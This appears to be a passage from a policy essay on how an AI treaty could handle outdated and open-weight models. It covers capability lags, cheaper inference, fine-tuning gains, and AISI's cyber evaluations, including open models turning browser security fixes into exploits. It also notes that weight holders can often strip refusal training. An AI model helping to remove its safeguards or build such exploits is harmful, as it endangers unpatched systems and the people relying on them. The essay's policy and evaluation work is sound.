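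GPT-4 has not become less capable in absolute terms, since a copy of the 2023 weights can do today whatever it could do then. Epoch AI recalculates its scores as it adds tests, which is why OpenAI's o3 has 147.06 in one of its tables and 147.27 in another, even though the model did not change.

Newer weapons can also make older ones outdated. Nerve agents made mustard look old-fashioned before the Second World War, because they kill at a far smaller dose. But Iraq still used mustard on a large scale in the 1980s, and it injured thousands of Iranians.

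### How far open-weight models lag

The gap between open and closed models measures how long an ability takes to get from a company's data centre to anyone with a disk. Raschka counted a gap of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, up from 64 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The count starts on the day a closed model first reached the same score, so it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lag could be longer.

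Epoch AI put the average lag for the first five months of 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. At closed models' longer-term average of 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take almost seven months, so they must have been improving faster than that or in larger jumps.

The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure is probably closer to the truth. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months is based on the length of the tasks models can complete. By its figures, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months,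 but trends like these often don't last that long.

For a ban, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the lag in general ones. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones on hacking. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, performed like closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against a whole network, it performed like one released almost seven months earlier. For open models from most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

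| What the tests measured | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, early 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Secret benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
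| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These estimates are all under a year, so banning a closed model would gain little time unless the ban also covered the developers of open models.

### From data centres to home computers

Many open models are too large for an ordinary computer, but smaller ones of similar ability follow. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% in June 2023. Ten months later Microsoft's Phi-3-medium scored 33% with 14 billion parameters, fewer than a hundredth as many. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so they may lag further behind in real use.

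Large models can also run on small machines, though slowly. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model with only 25 gigabytes of working memory. A program can do this by reading weights from the disk as it needs them. The parameters that Kimi K3 uses for each token take up about 58 gigabytes. A fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so a computer that had to fetch all of them every time would take about eight seconds per token, or roughly 10,000 tokens a day. That is far too slow for searching a large program for flaws, but it might be enough for someone who wanted a few pages of advice.

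Using a given level of ability also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. An old model benefits from only part of this, because much of the saving comes from replacing it with a smaller one. But a ban aimed at the ability would have to cover the smaller model too. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability also falls, by about sixfold a year.

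### Whether outdated means harmless

The strongest argument for ignoring old models comes from software security. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser in January, and by March the developer has fixed it and users have installed the update, attacks using that flaw no longer work. Defenders with newer models may also find the remaining flaws before attackers with older ones do. AISI describes the period before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

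This protects people from the attacks that an old model has already found, but the model can still look for new ones. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish their code, including fixes that haven't yet reached users. An attacker can compare the fixed code with the old code to find the flaw, then attack people still waiting for the update. Each new release gives even an outdated model new fixes to work from. If the price fell as fast as *The Price of Progress* suggests, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years.

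Some targets also never get the fix. Hospitals and factories run equipment for decades, and its software may be older than any model. AISI's test networks contain known kinds of weakness and have no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. Neglected networks may be much more similar to the test networks.

Advice on biological weapons probably loses value more slowly. The human immune system can't be patched every month like software, and a correct method for growing a bacterium will still work in ten years. Governments can develop vaccines and drugs, and DNA companies can screen orders more carefully, which might make some of an old model's advice less useful. But these defences take years and work against particular agents. Protection can also lapse, and most people born since routine smallpox vaccination ended have no immunity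 to that virus.

The harm an old model can still do therefore depends on how much the defences against it have improved. How far it lags behind the best current models is poor evidence of this, because a newer model can make an old one less popular without protecting anyone from the old one.

### Making old weights more capable

A stored model keeps its abilities, and its owner may be able to add to them. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in September 2024, and it scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's table. Five months later, a group including researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington published s1.1-32B, a Qwen2.5 model they had trained further, which scored 63.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the lead over guessing rose from 22 points to almost 39. A few points of the gain may come from differences in how people ran the tests.

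The group used only 1,000 worked examples, and training the first version of the model took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, those chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time. The draft's cap on further training is 4,000 times as high, and states would not have to declare a cluster of 16 such chips. However, part of the gain came from a newer and stronger model, DeepSeek's R1, which produced the worked examples for s1.1. If a ban had removed all such models, finding equally good examples would have been harder.

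Developers with more resources can improve a published model further. When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, its scores were 95 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, about level with the best closed models of late April. Further training produced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a closed model released on 1 September. The extra training therefore added the equivalent of about four months of progress at the frontier, and the improved model could do things that no public model could do when K3 came out.

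Other gains need no training. AISI gave each model five attempts at its short tasks, and more attempts help if the user can recognise a success. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 20%, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five tries and almost 99% in twenty. As computing gets cheaper, the user of an old model can afford more tries. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 71 runs of the weaker model. Repeated tries work well for hacking, where an attack either gets into the system or doesn't, but badly for biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. They don't help with a task that the model can never do.

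Better tools might help with some of those tasks. On AISI's main test network, GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. If the problem was planning, a program that kept notes and divided up the work might help the model get further without any change to its weights. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. It adds that people who have a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so an old model's past refusals don't show what it could be made to do.

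### A treaty category for old models

A treaty could still use a category for outdated AI models, similar to the one for old chemical weapons. Public sites hold huge numbers of models, and many are too weak to be dangerous. Inspectors would waste most of their time if they had to treat each one like a new leading model.

The Chemical Weapons Convention can use 1925 as a cut-off because every munition made before then has been deteriorating for a century. A model's date is a much weaker guide because its weights don't deteriorate. It could still serve as a rough first filter. GPT-2 came out in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and it is hard to imagine a use for it that would justify an inspection. But a 2024 cut-off would exempt Qwen2.5-32B, which developers improved a great deal the following winter.

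Drafters might instead exempt models that have fallen far enough behind, such as any model at least 10 points below the leader on Epoch AI's index. If the top score rose 14 points a year, a leading model would become exempt in under nine months, while keeping every ability that had led governments to ban it. If the treaty stopped the training of better models, the top score would stop rising and no more models would become exempt.

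That leaves a test of what the model can do. Governments would choose a dangerous ability, set a limit *T*, and exempt a model with score *s* only if

*s* + *m* < *T*

where *m* is a margin for later improvement. The examples of s1.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the margin should be large. Testers would have to remove the model's safeguards first, give it good tools and many attempts, and try some further training. Different testers would still get different answers, and governments that couldn't agree on when a shell is too rusty to fire would probably argue about *T* and *m* for years. They might end up doing what the OPCW's inspectors did and borrow criteria from the few states that have them, such as Britain and the United States.

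A model might also lose its exemption. Someone could publish a better way to train it, connect it to new laboratory equipment or combine it with another model. A defence could also fail, for example if a virus became resistant to the only drug against it. Degraded munitions almost never become usable again, although someone might recover the agent from a shell that has rusted through. Old models would therefore need to be retested at regular intervals and after any major advance in training or tools.

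The new tests would be useful only if governments could act on a bad result. They could order a company to stop running an exempt model kept on its own servers, and check that it had. But nobody could recall a model once its weights were public. An exemption for an open-weight model would be permanent in practice, so governments would have reason to require a larger safety margin for it than for a closed model.
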